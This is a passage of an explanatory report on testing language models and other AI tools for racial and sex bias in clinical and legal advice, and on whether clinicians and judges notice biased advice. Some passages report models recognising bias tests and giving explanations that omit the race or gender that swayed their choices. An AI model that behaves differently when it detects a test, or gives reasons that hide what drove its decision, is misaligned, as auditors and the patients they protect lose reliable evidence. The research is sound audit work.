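4. Count how often the answer differs between the two versions, and how often it differs between repeats of the same version. The second figure is the noise floor.
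5. Check whether the changes mostly favour one group.
6. Correct for the number of comparisons.

Paired-case tests need repeated runs because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this variation with FairMedAgent, their software for testing models that make several clinical decisions in a row. They ran one model ten times on each of 16 invented patients and changed nothing between runs. On average, two runs disagreed on 8.7% of the yes-or-no decisions. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither the size of the model nor its maker predicted it.

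Most models have a setting called temperature that controls how random their output is. At temperature zero, three of four models running on the researchers' own computer stopped contradicting themselves, but a model on a provider's servers still did so in 2.3% of comparisons. An auditor should still use the deployed system's settings, because a model can behave differently at temperature zero than at its usual setting.

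A test without a noise floor can easily mislead. In a small pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues compared 24 decisions about a standard patient with the same decisions about a Black woman on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. Six changed. When they repeated the standard version word for word, five changed. (One prompt in the pilot also had different wording by mistake, so they drew no conclusion about bias from it.)

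*Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added a race and sex to 150 medical exam questions, and six models changed 20.3% of 5,400 answers. Without a noise floor for the same models and questions, nobody can tell how much of the 20.3% is bias. If a question didn't open with the patient's age, the added line also gave it as 45, even for a newborn, which may have changed some answers.

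### What an excess of three points means

Suppose a model decides whether patients are urgent. It changes 12% of its answers when the auditor swaps the patient's race and 9% when the auditor changes nothing. The excess over the noise floor is 3 points. It would be natural to conclude that race affects the decision for 3% of patients, but that may be far too low. Here are two imaginary models that both produce these figures on 100 cases:

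| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which race has an effect | 3 | 48 |
| Chance of "urgent" in those cases, White version | 0% | 0% |
| Chance of "urgent" in those cases, Black version | 100% | 25% |
| Answers that change when race changes | 12% | 12% |
| Noise floor, averaged over both versions | 9% | 9% |
| Extra "urgent" answers for Black versions | 3 per 100 | 12 per 100 |

In Model 1, all the noise comes from the other 97 cases. In Model 2, it comes from the Black versions of the 48 affected cases, where the model's decisions are inconsistent. Overall, race affects Model 2's decisions four times as much as Model 1's, yet the excess is the same for both.

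In Bellibatlu and colleagues' formula for a yes-or-no answer, the expected rate of change is the average noise floor of the two versions plus the square of the shift in probability, averaged over the cases. For Model 2, the second term is 0.48 × 0.25² = 0.03. Because the shift is squared, if race moved the probability by 10 points in every case, the rate of change would rise by only one point, which an auditor could easily miss. A model whose rate of change is no higher than its noise floor may therefore still be biased.

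Counting how many changes go in each direction works better. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 pairs, with one answer to each version, and the answers differ in 120 pairs. If race has no effect, the model should rate the Black version as more urgent in about 60 of those pairs and the White version in about 60. If the split is 75 to 45, the Black versions get 30 extra "urgent" answers per 1,000, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. The test can still miss effects that cancel out, such as when the model rates chest pain as more urgent in Black patients but headaches as less urgent.

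### Tests of medical advice

Doctors in the US give minority patients less treatment for pain than White patients, so researchers have asked whether language models learned to do the same. In November 2026, Young and Matthews completed one of the largest tests, reported in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). They used six cases of acute pain drafted with an AI model and 50 written by a clinician. Each patient appeared as a man and a woman of each of four races, identified either by a label or only by a name. The researchers compared each version with the one describing a White man.

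In an early trial, the case included the patient's own pain score, and two of the four models copied that number every time. Copying would have hidden any bias, so the researchers removed the score.

The main study tested 17 models in 24 configurations. None of its 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the total number of comparisons. The evidence of equal treatment is strong for pain ratings, because on the 50 clinician-written cases the researchers could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale in 237 of 238 comparisons.

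The evidence on opioids is weaker. The first part of the study, with only six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. With the 50 cases, the researchers could rule out a 10-point difference in how often a model offered an opioid in 229 of 238 comparisons, but a 5-point difference in only 170. In one study of emergency patients that Young and Matthews cite, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. The models mostly don't seem to have a gap that large, but they could have a gap half that size.

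Six differences did remain significant under a milder correction that counted only the comparisons within one configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. For example, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash offered Black men an opioid about 10 percentage points more often than White men when it reasoned before answering. The differences between models were much larger. For the same White man, one model recommended the high dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%.

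In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) found a more consistent gap in the same direction. They took 120 real emergency cases, changed the patient's stated race, and asked teams of models for a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Each team had five copies of one model, which answered separately, discussed the case for two rounds and then decided. The researchers tested five models with four ways of arranging the discussion, and ran each of the 20 combinations three times. In 57 of the 60 runs, the teams rated Black patients as more urgent on average than otherwise identical White patients, and in the other three there was no gap.

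The average gap for each kind of team was between 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level, equivalent to moving two to seven patients in every 100 up one level because of their race. This gap is unlikely to be noise. When the models answered separately, changing the patient's race changed 6% to 11% of their triage levels. Random changes would have gone both ways about equally, but Llama rated the Black version more urgent in 99 of its changed cases and the White version more urgent in 11. However, all 57 runs used the same 120 cases, so they are not independent confirmations, and the researchers give only descriptive estimates, without significance tests.

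White patients are at a disadvantage here because they might wait longer than Black patients with the same symptoms. The models tended to assign less urgent triage levels than those in the original hospital records, so for four of the five models, the ratings for the Black versions were slightly closer to the recorded levels.

Telling the model that wrote the final decision to be fair, or removing all mention of race from what it read, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02, because the team members' triage levels already contained the bias. Telling every model to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 kinds of team. Removing race from the case before any model saw it made the two versions identical, which necessarily eliminated the gap, and had little effect on accuracy. In a real hospital, though, the notes would still contain proxies for race.

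Earlier tests also disagree. Young and Matthews cite one that found differences in pain treatment by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3, and another that found none in GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Omar and others of emergency cases, in which models recommended more urgent or more invasive care for marginalised patients.

People also ask language models which doctor to see, so bias can affect doctors as well as patients. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) had seven mostly small models choose among five invented family doctors, collecting 40,068 answers. They randomly varied each doctor's name, rating, fee and other details to separate the effect of each. On average, a doctor had a 20% chance of being picked. A female name raised this by 2.5 percentage points. Compared with White names, Hispanic names raised it by 2.8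 points, South Asian names by 2.9 and Black names by 1.3, while East Asian names made no clear difference. A patient rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 had a much larger effect, raising it by 31 points.

These effects may be partly due to the particular names used, since the researchers found that different names for the same group did not do equally well. The preferences may also vary between models. In an informal pilot, four newer Claude models chose doctors with East Asian names most often, but each model made only 50 choices.

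### Tests of legal advice

A parent facing divorce may ask a chatbot what a court is likely to decide. Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLMs*, gave four models an invented Czech divorce and asked how the parents should divide care of the children. One parent always had a problem, such as depression or violence. The parents were "Adam" and "Eve" in one version and "Parent1" and "Parent2" in the other. This table gives the average share of care for the parent with the problem:

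| Problem | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 47% | 51% | 49% | 49% |
| Injecting drugs | 15% | 13% | 19% | 16% |
| Violence against the other parent | 22% | 39% | 25% | 25% |
| Moving the children without consent | 43% | 63% | 46% | 59% |

The version without names is important because the two parents differed in more than their names. Eve and Parent2 had taken parental leave, earned less and came second in the text. When one parent moved the children away, Eve got 20 points more than Adam, and Parent2 got 13 points more than Parent1. The names therefore account for about 7 of the 20 points, though the models may have inferred that the parent who took leave was the mother.

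For violence, nearly all of the 17-point gap seems to come from the names. But only two of the models produced this gap, and one of those results looks odd. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a violent Adam 27% of the care and a violent Eve 68%. If the model or the software had swapped the two parents' shares in its answers about Eve, her real figure would be 32%, close to the 30% for Parent2. The researchers generally didn't keep the models' full answers, so this is hard to check. They call the results preliminary, did no significance tests, and had to discard 386 of 2,880 answers.

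Judges are more likely to use AI for summarising rulings or finding precedents than for deciding custody. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tested 13 models on such tasks with a Korean set of 1,414 true-or-false questions. The questions on demographic bias change only details such as a person's gender, nationality or region in a real ruling, to check whether the model still gives the same answer about a summary or a legal issue. Other questions repeat a prompt to measure random variation, which can then be compared with the effect of changing those details. However, true-or-false questions can't reveal differences in tone, and a summary that describes one defendant less kindly than another could influence a judge.

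An earlier test, JudiFair, covered 16 models and 65 kinds of label, some demographic and some procedural. The models' simulated judgments showed widespread bias and inconsistency.

Two other experiments examined irrelevant influences other than demographics. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) had GPT-4o decide an appeal against a war crimes conviction 100 times. They varied whether the precedent favoured upholding the conviction and whether the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o followed the precedent, and sympathy for the defendant had no significant effect on its rulings. When the precedent favoured upholding the conviction, GPT-4o did so in 49 of 50 rulings. In an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges, sympathy did affect the rulings, and only 40% upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction under that precedent.

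The sympathetic defendant was a remorseful Croat and the other an unrepentant Serb, so nationality changed along with sympathy. The result therefore suggests that neither had a large effect, unless the two effects cancelled out. GPT-4o is now an old model, but Posner and Saran report that tests of many other models gave largely similar results. The tests do not show whether a judge should ignore sympathy, and people disagree about how strictly judges should follow rules.

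In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) tested five models for two other biases. People tend to think better of someone's character once that person has been a victim. When a classmate had broken a student's iPad, the models rated the student 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.5 points for people. The models also made a prestigious company pay roughly one and a half to three times as much as an ordinary one for the same discrimination, compared with three times as much in the human benchmark. An expert witness's university affected the models' answers less than it affected people's.

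These comparisons are rough because there were only about ten answers per version. Gemini's awards in the company case ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Prestige is also somewhat relevant to damages if a court wants the penalty to be large enough to affect a rich company.

An auditor should report such effects separately from demographic bias, because the remedies differ and a model can have one without the other. These effects can still harm a demographic group indirectly. A model that favours people in prestigious jobs will favour whichever groups hold more of those jobs, even if it ignores race and sex.

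### Why the results conflict

Studies disagree partly because many are too small to detect a gap as small as the one Wang and colleagues found in triage, which was about 0.05 of a level. If the standard deviation of triage levels across patients is around 0.7, that gap is about 0.07 standard deviations. The racial gaps found in recent tests with labels or names mostly favoured minorities. Gillani and Baig suggest that developers may have overcorrected when trying to make models fair, but nobody has established this for the models they tested.

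The result of a test can also depend on how it signals group membership. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and co-authors compared how language models judged speakers of African American English and of standard American English. The models assigned speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, convicted them and sentenced them to death more often, although the same models could say positive things about Black people when race was stated. Those models are now several generations old, so the study's figures may not apply to current ones, but it is still a reason not to assume that a model unaffected by the word "Black" will also be unaffected by dialect.

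Replacing labels with names, a subtler cue, did not reveal a hidden penalty in the pain study, but it did show how much one name can affect the results. The model gemma3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Most of that difference came from one of the two White male names, Greg Baker, whose pain it rated lowest of all 16 names. With the other, Todd Walsh, the gap almost disappeared. An auditor who used Greg Baker as the only White male name might have reported a bias against White men. Young and Matthews also cite a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different cues for the same group led to different conclusions about the size and even the direction of bias.

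Another possible cause is the form of the question. In a study of charitable aid, the same models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. The researchers sent five models 40,726 requests for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four people, using applications and patient cases that differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the reversal did not appear.

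The hiring results rule out a ranking penalty as large as 0.067 of a place in the list, the largest in the aid study. The triage results rule out only penalties above 0.23 of a place, so a smaller one might exist. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the effect in the aid study and not significant after correction.

List order also affected the models' rankings. The first person listed gained 0.11 of a place, about twice the largest demographic effect on that measure, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. In the study of doctors, the fifth person listed was 6 points less likely to be chosen than the first. If an auditor always lists the White applicant first, a preference for the first position will look like a racial preference, a problem that rotating the order fixes.

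Models can also recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they identified it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. That doesn't prove they were hiding a preference, because they also ranked applicants equally when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood. Equal ranking is the right answer when applications are otherwise identical, but an auditor can learn very little from it about how the model would treat people who really differ.

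To disguise the test, the researchers varied the quality of the four people's applications and balanced the names across many lists, so that each race had strong and weak applications equally often. Only 2% of the models' free answers mentioned fairness or bias. When the researchers instead offered several possible purposes to choose from, the models picked "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised lists, but also for 74% of lists with no racial difference, so the options had apparently prompted the answer.

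Auditors also make mistakes. In part of the same study, the Black and White names had been attached to different applications, and rewording the question seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points relative to White applicants'. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

### Explanations that leave out the bias

Asking a model for its reasons may not reveal its bias. Gillani and Baig analysed 21,143 of the reasons that models gave for their choices of doctor. Depending on the model, 57% to 91% of the reasons mentioned the doctor's rating. At most 0.03% mentioned gender and at most 0.03% mentioned ethnicity, although both had influenced the choices.

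Wang and colleagues found the same in triage when they reran some teams and had every model write out its reasoning. The final triage level differed between the Black and White versions in 62 of 720 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race. An explanation for one version can accurately cite the patient's pulse and symptoms without showing why the other version got a different level.

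Even an honest explanation of a decision might do little to reveal a small effect. If a female name raises a doctor's chance of selection from 20% to 22.5%, most of the women the model selects would have been selected anyway. No single choice is clearly due to the name, so the effect is visible only across many choices.

In the planted-bias experiments described earlier, models often mentioned race in their explanations when it determined their answer, but they seldom mentioned age. A mention of race is therefore a useful warning, but its absence is no evidence of fairness. People's explanations have the same weakness, as with the federal judges who favoured the sympathetic defendant but never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

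### From a tested model to a deployed product

Hospitals and law firms use products rather than bare models. A product adds its own instructions, document search, safety filters and software for placing orders, and any of these can add or remove a bias. Even one setting can change the advice a lot. DeepSeek's model offered opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often when it reasoned before answering. Vohra and Ravikiran found no difference when the model submitted its decision through a software function instead of as text, but that is only one of the many changes a product involves.

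Combining models can preserve or widen a racial gap. For each of the five models that Wang and colleagues tested, at least one way of arranging the discussion gave the team a gap at least as large as the one in its members' separate answers, but the arrangement that did so varied by model. A hospital that buys a team of models therefore can't rely on testing each one separately. It could run the whole product on both versions of a case and compare the final decisions, then repeat the test after updates, because providers can change a model without changing its name.

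Real patients also differ in ways that a paired test deliberately removes. Doctors write more negative descriptions in Black patients' notes, and a model may respond to those descriptions. Both versions of a paired case have the same notes, so the test can't detect this bias, just as swapping the patient's race would not have revealed the bias in the health-cost algorithm. To detect bias that enters through the records, an auditor has to compare real patients, as an outcome audit does.

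### When equal care is bad care

A model can treat both versions of every case identically and still treat both badly. The smallest model in the pain study, llama3.2, gave each of the six acute-pain cases one fixed pain rating in every repeated run, regardless of the patient's race or sex, so by that measure it was perfectly fair. But on the 50 clinician-written cases, it recommended the high opioid dose more than 90% of the time, while the clinician had always chosen the low dose. Its full answer matched the clinician's in only 5% of responses. Young and Matthews caution that a higher dose may suit some of these patients, but a model that almost always recommends it is hardly fitting the dose to each patient's needs.

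A paired test would also find no difference between groups if a model undertreated everyone's pain. Comparing the model's answers with clinical guidelines would help only if the guidelines were sound, and Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that guidelines come from the same health system whose disparities prompted the tests. Undertreating every group equally can still harm one group more than others. If a model underrates the urgency of sickle cell pain for everyone, most of the patients harmed will be Black.

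## Experiments on whether clinicians and judges notice bias

Hospitals and courts often treat the person using a tool as the last safeguard against its errors, because a doctor can ignore an alert and a judge can depart from a risk score. Researchers have tested this safeguard by knowingly giving people wrong or biased advice. Many participants followed it, including trained doctors and people who had noticed that the tool made mistakes.

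Automation bias, which the Dutch inspectors saw as a risk with OXREC, is much older than language models. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military and explained the bias as a problem of attention. People were most likely to skip their own check when they had many other things to think about, as staff on a busy ward usually do.

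### Doctors given wrong advice by language models

In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The second group's average includes the three cases with sound advice, so if their scores on those cases did not fall, the loss on the flawed ones was about twice the overall gap.

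In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at when doctors defer to AI. They built CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites medical sources. The 46 participants, nearly all qualified dermatologists, first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and could change their own answer.

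CORA raised doctors' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Doctors corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing its advice and abandoned 23 right ones. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who thought that no citation supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought that at least one citation supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. The researchers didn't assign convincing citations at random, so harder questions may explain some of the gap.

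*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports more reassuring results from a trial with pathologists, who were misled into adopting a wrong AI answer in only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings (0.2%). The rate is low partly because the AI was wrong in just 120 of those readings. The pathologists were misled in a tenth of those 120, and perhaps in a larger share of the ones they would otherwise have got right.

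In all three studies, a competent doctor could in principle have recognised the error from the case in front of them. Doctors still missed many of these overt errors, and a bias against a group should be harder to notice.

### Advice biased against a group

The largest recent test of biased advice comes from hiring. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) had 528 people screen résumés with recommendations from simulated AI models, some of them racially biased. HR Dive reports that participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI was moderately biased, participants' choices matched its bias, whichever group it favoured. When it was severely biased, their choices were only slightly less biased than its recommendations.

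In an earlier experiment, reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or call the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each man was African-American or Caucasian, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

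One group of participants had no AI. The others got advice from a language model, which the researchers had either left unbiased or trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", or only a flag for risk of violence.

The table shows odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1 means the man's race or religion made no difference. For example, a ratio of 1.54 would raise a 30% chance of a police call to 40%.

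| | No AI | Biased AI, instruction | Biased AI, flag only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American man | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim man | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American man | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim man | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios in the "instruction" column differ significantly from 1. People who showed no bias on their own became biased when given instructions from the model, and clinical experience did not clearly protect them.

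The flag seems to have worked by weakening the advice. When the biased model recommended calling the police, the instruction nearly tripled clinicians' odds of doing so, while the flag had no significant effect. The flag also weakened the unbiased model's advice, which multiplied those odds by 2.74 when worded as an instruction and by 1.57 when worded as a flag. A hospital that words its alerts as descriptions may therefore reduce the harm from a biased tool even if no one notices the bias, but it may also lose some of the benefit of a sound one.

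In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US doctors a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a White man or a Black woman. After advice from GPT-4, the doctors' accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman, so the advice did not widen the gap between them. The experiment could not show whether doctors would notice biased advice, because GPT-4's advice did not differ by race or sex and each doctor saw only one patient.

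### Explanations that failed to warn clinicians

Users who can't recognise a bias from a tool's answers might recognise it from the reasons the tool gives. The best-known test of this idea is a study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in *JAMA* in 2023. They ran it between April 2022 and January 2023 with models that read chest X-rays, so the technology is dated, but few later experiments have tested the question as directly.

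The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and an X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and then six with AI predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

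Half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heatmap over the X-ray that highlighted the areas the model had relied on most. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmap for a pneumonia patient highlighted part of the lung for the accurate model and bones for the age-biased model. Bone density reveals a patient's age but is unrelated to pneumonia.

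| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The figures are changes from the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 lost percentage points (uncertainty range −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped a little but did not restore the lost accuracy. According to The Hospitalist, clinicians lost accuracy mainly by accepting diagnoses that patients didn't have. Jabbour was surprised that participants did not notice when heatmaps highlighted entirely the wrong places.

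Some participants may not have known what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of them were unaware that AI could be biased by patient demographics. The participants were also younger than average, and because they were answering a web survey, they may have taken less care than with real patients. But the heatmaps gave them a visible clue in every biased case, which a nurse reading a risk score of 22% doesn't get.

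Other studies suggest that explanations do little to improve judgment. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% with an added heatmap, but the second increase was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained errors. In the CORA study, citations that appeared supportive were associated with the same kind of misplaced trust. An explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive, and the paired-case tests showed that models' explanations seldom mention the patient's group.

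### Errors that outlast the tool

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people return to their old judgment when a biased AI tool is switched off, as a hospital might expect its staff to do. Volunteers, who were not recruited as clinicians, diagnosed an invented disease by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in an image. A simulated AI gave the right answer for most images but was always wrong about those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Without help, people rarely got these images wrong.

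In the second experiment, people with the AI misclassified 35% of those images, and people without it misclassified 6%. After the researchers removed the AI, the first group still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the others. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only slightly after the AI was removed, from 37% to 33%. People who had used the AI also tended to extend its error to images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which they had never seen it classify.

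Most participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In the second experiment, 58% of those who used it reported detecting errors, and in the third, 81% of all participants did. Evidently, people can still follow a tool after noticing that it is sometimes wrong.

The experiment gave online participants a simple task that lasted minutes, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a hospital. If doctors keep a tool's bias after they stop using it, their later diagnoses are a poor standard for auditing that tool, and a model trained on those diagnoses could learn the same bias.

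### Judges who see risk scores

Judges have been easier to study in real courts than doctors in real hospitals. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score when they sentenced people for certain nonviolent felonies, and recommending that low-scoring defendants avoid jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it, who were nearly identical in risk. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The score therefore influenced judges, but fewer than half of the defendants recommended for an alternative to jail or prison got one.

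Judges departed from the score most systematically for young defendants. Youth raises the risk score because young people reoffend more, but courts have long treated it as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by only 4. The score measured risk, while the judges also cared about blame, so these overrides don't show that they had found a mistake in the score.

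Some judges may not have realised how much a defendant's age affected the risk score. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the “black box”* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were very familiar with the risk tool they used. A judge who doesn't know that a "high risk" label mainly reflects age may read it as a sign of bad character.

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score changed racial disparities across the state, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient towards White defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Alex Albright reported a similar pattern in a 2019 study of bail in Kentucky, where judges more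 often overrode a lenient recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar White defendants.

Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial, whereas the studies above compared people before and after a reform or on either side of a cutoff. In the trial, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a Wisconsin judge saw the score and recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool, only in randomly selected bail cases. Seeing them had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on racial differences in those decisions. A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that when the judge and the tool disagreed, the tool was usually harsher.

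One judge can't represent a whole profession, and a trial may affect how judges behave. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how an experiment's design can affect a judge's response to scores. But the broader evidence supports the same conclusion. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and concluded that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. They also found high override rates and little evidence about when overrides improve decisions.

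### How overrides can hide a bias or add one

Frequent overrides can mean that judges are catching a tool's mistakes, but they can also mean that the judges are biased. Suppose two courts each see 100 Black and 100 White defendants, and the two groups are equally likely to reoffend. Overrides could be frequent in both courts, even if the first has a biased tool and judges who compensate for it, and the second has a fair tool and judges who favour White defendants.

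| | Biased tool | Fair tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants flagged | 40 | 30 |
| White defendants flagged | 30 | 30 |
| Flagged Black defendants released | 10 | 3 |
| Flagged White defendants released | 0 | 9 |
| Black defendants jailed | 30 | 27 |
| White defendants jailed | 30 | 21 |

(For simplicity, judges jail nobody whom the tool has not flagged.)

An auditor who looked only at the first court's decisions would find no disparity, even though the tool is biased and a new judge who trusted it would jail ten more Black defendants. The current judges may also have released the wrong ten people, leaving some harmless defendants in jail while the totals look fair. In the second court, an audit of the tool alone would find no bias, because the disparity comes entirely from the judges' overrides.

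An auditor therefore needs both the tool's output and the final decision for every case. A recorded reason for each override would also help, though people's stated reasons can leave out what influenced them.

Even then, it can be hard to tell whether an override was justified. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges see things the tool doesn't. Some may be informative, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, while others are noise, such as the judge's fatigue or a defendant's manner. *Triage Score* (2026) describes another randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in which the researchers had all the information available to the judges, including affidavits setting out the grounds for arrest. They could therefore compare cases that looked alike to a judge as well as to the tool.

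### When expertise helps

Expertise helped most when the expert could check the tool's answer against evidence in the case. Dermatologists usually rejected CORA's wrong answers when its sources didn't support them, and pathologists could look at the tissue themselves. Experts can't check a risk score this way because the outcome it predicts hasn't happened yet. Even if they could, a single case wouldn't reveal a latent bias.

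Users can learn from experience that a tool is biased against a group only if they learn the outcomes, and they may see only some of them. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has larger consequences for the judge than detaining someone who would not have reoffended. A release that leads to a new crime may make the news, but no one can observe that a detained person would not have reoffended. A judge could therefore spend years using a tool that overstates one group's risk and see only cases that seem to justify caution.

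### Which aids have been tested

Training did not prevent the errors in the Pakistani trial. But all the doctors took the same 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

Warnings have some effect. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute repeated their cell-image task and told some participants how reliable the AI was. Participants copied the AI's systematic error in 13% of the relevant images if told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, 20% if told that 80% were correct, and 29% if told nothing. The last group copied the error most often even though they later estimated the AI's error rate quite accurately.

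A general warning that AI can be biased worked less consistently. In the last experiment, the error rate with the AI was 32% for people who had read the warning and 35% for those who had not. People working without AI had an error rate of 4%. When both groups then worked without the AI, the warned group's error rate was 15% and the unwarned group's was 24%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

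There is only weak evidence that **forming a view before seeing the AI's advice** protects people from its bias. In Vicente and Matute's earlier study, people who had just classified 40 images on their own with few mistakes still made the AI's error 37% of the time after seeing its advice. The dermatologists in the CORA study had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or the second opinion. The trial shows that both arrangements can be useful, but it doesn't show that either exposes bias.

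**Having other models check the advice** has produced the most promising result with doctors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other language models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9.

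The traffic light can warn a doctor about a mistake that the other models detect, but it would probably miss a bias that all the models share. The five models in the triage tests described earlier were all biased in the same direction on race, so checking one against the others would mostly have confirmed the bias.

**Logged overrides and group-level feedback** are still proposals that these experiments did not test. A hospital could regularly show its staff how many patients in each group fell ill after a low score. In the imaginary hospital with the five-point error, the gap on one ward could easily be due to chance. But with 1,000 patients from each group, staff would see 60 missed illnesses in group A and 90 in group B, and would have good reason to ask for an audit. Researchers would still have to test how staff use such figures while waiting for the audit. A nurse who knows that group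 B's scores are too low on average could add five points to each, but might also add far too much, or stop trusting the scores for everyone.

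## Who checks deployed tools, and who is obliged to

Doctors and judges seldom notice a biased tool while they are using it, so somebody has to compare its results across groups. Most US hospitals that use predictive AI report making this comparison for at least some of their tools. Hardly anyone has published an evaluation of any kind for tools used in UK courts and tribunals. The law does little to change this. In 2026 the European Union postponed its main legal requirements, and the US government decided to repeal one of its own.

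### What US hospitals report

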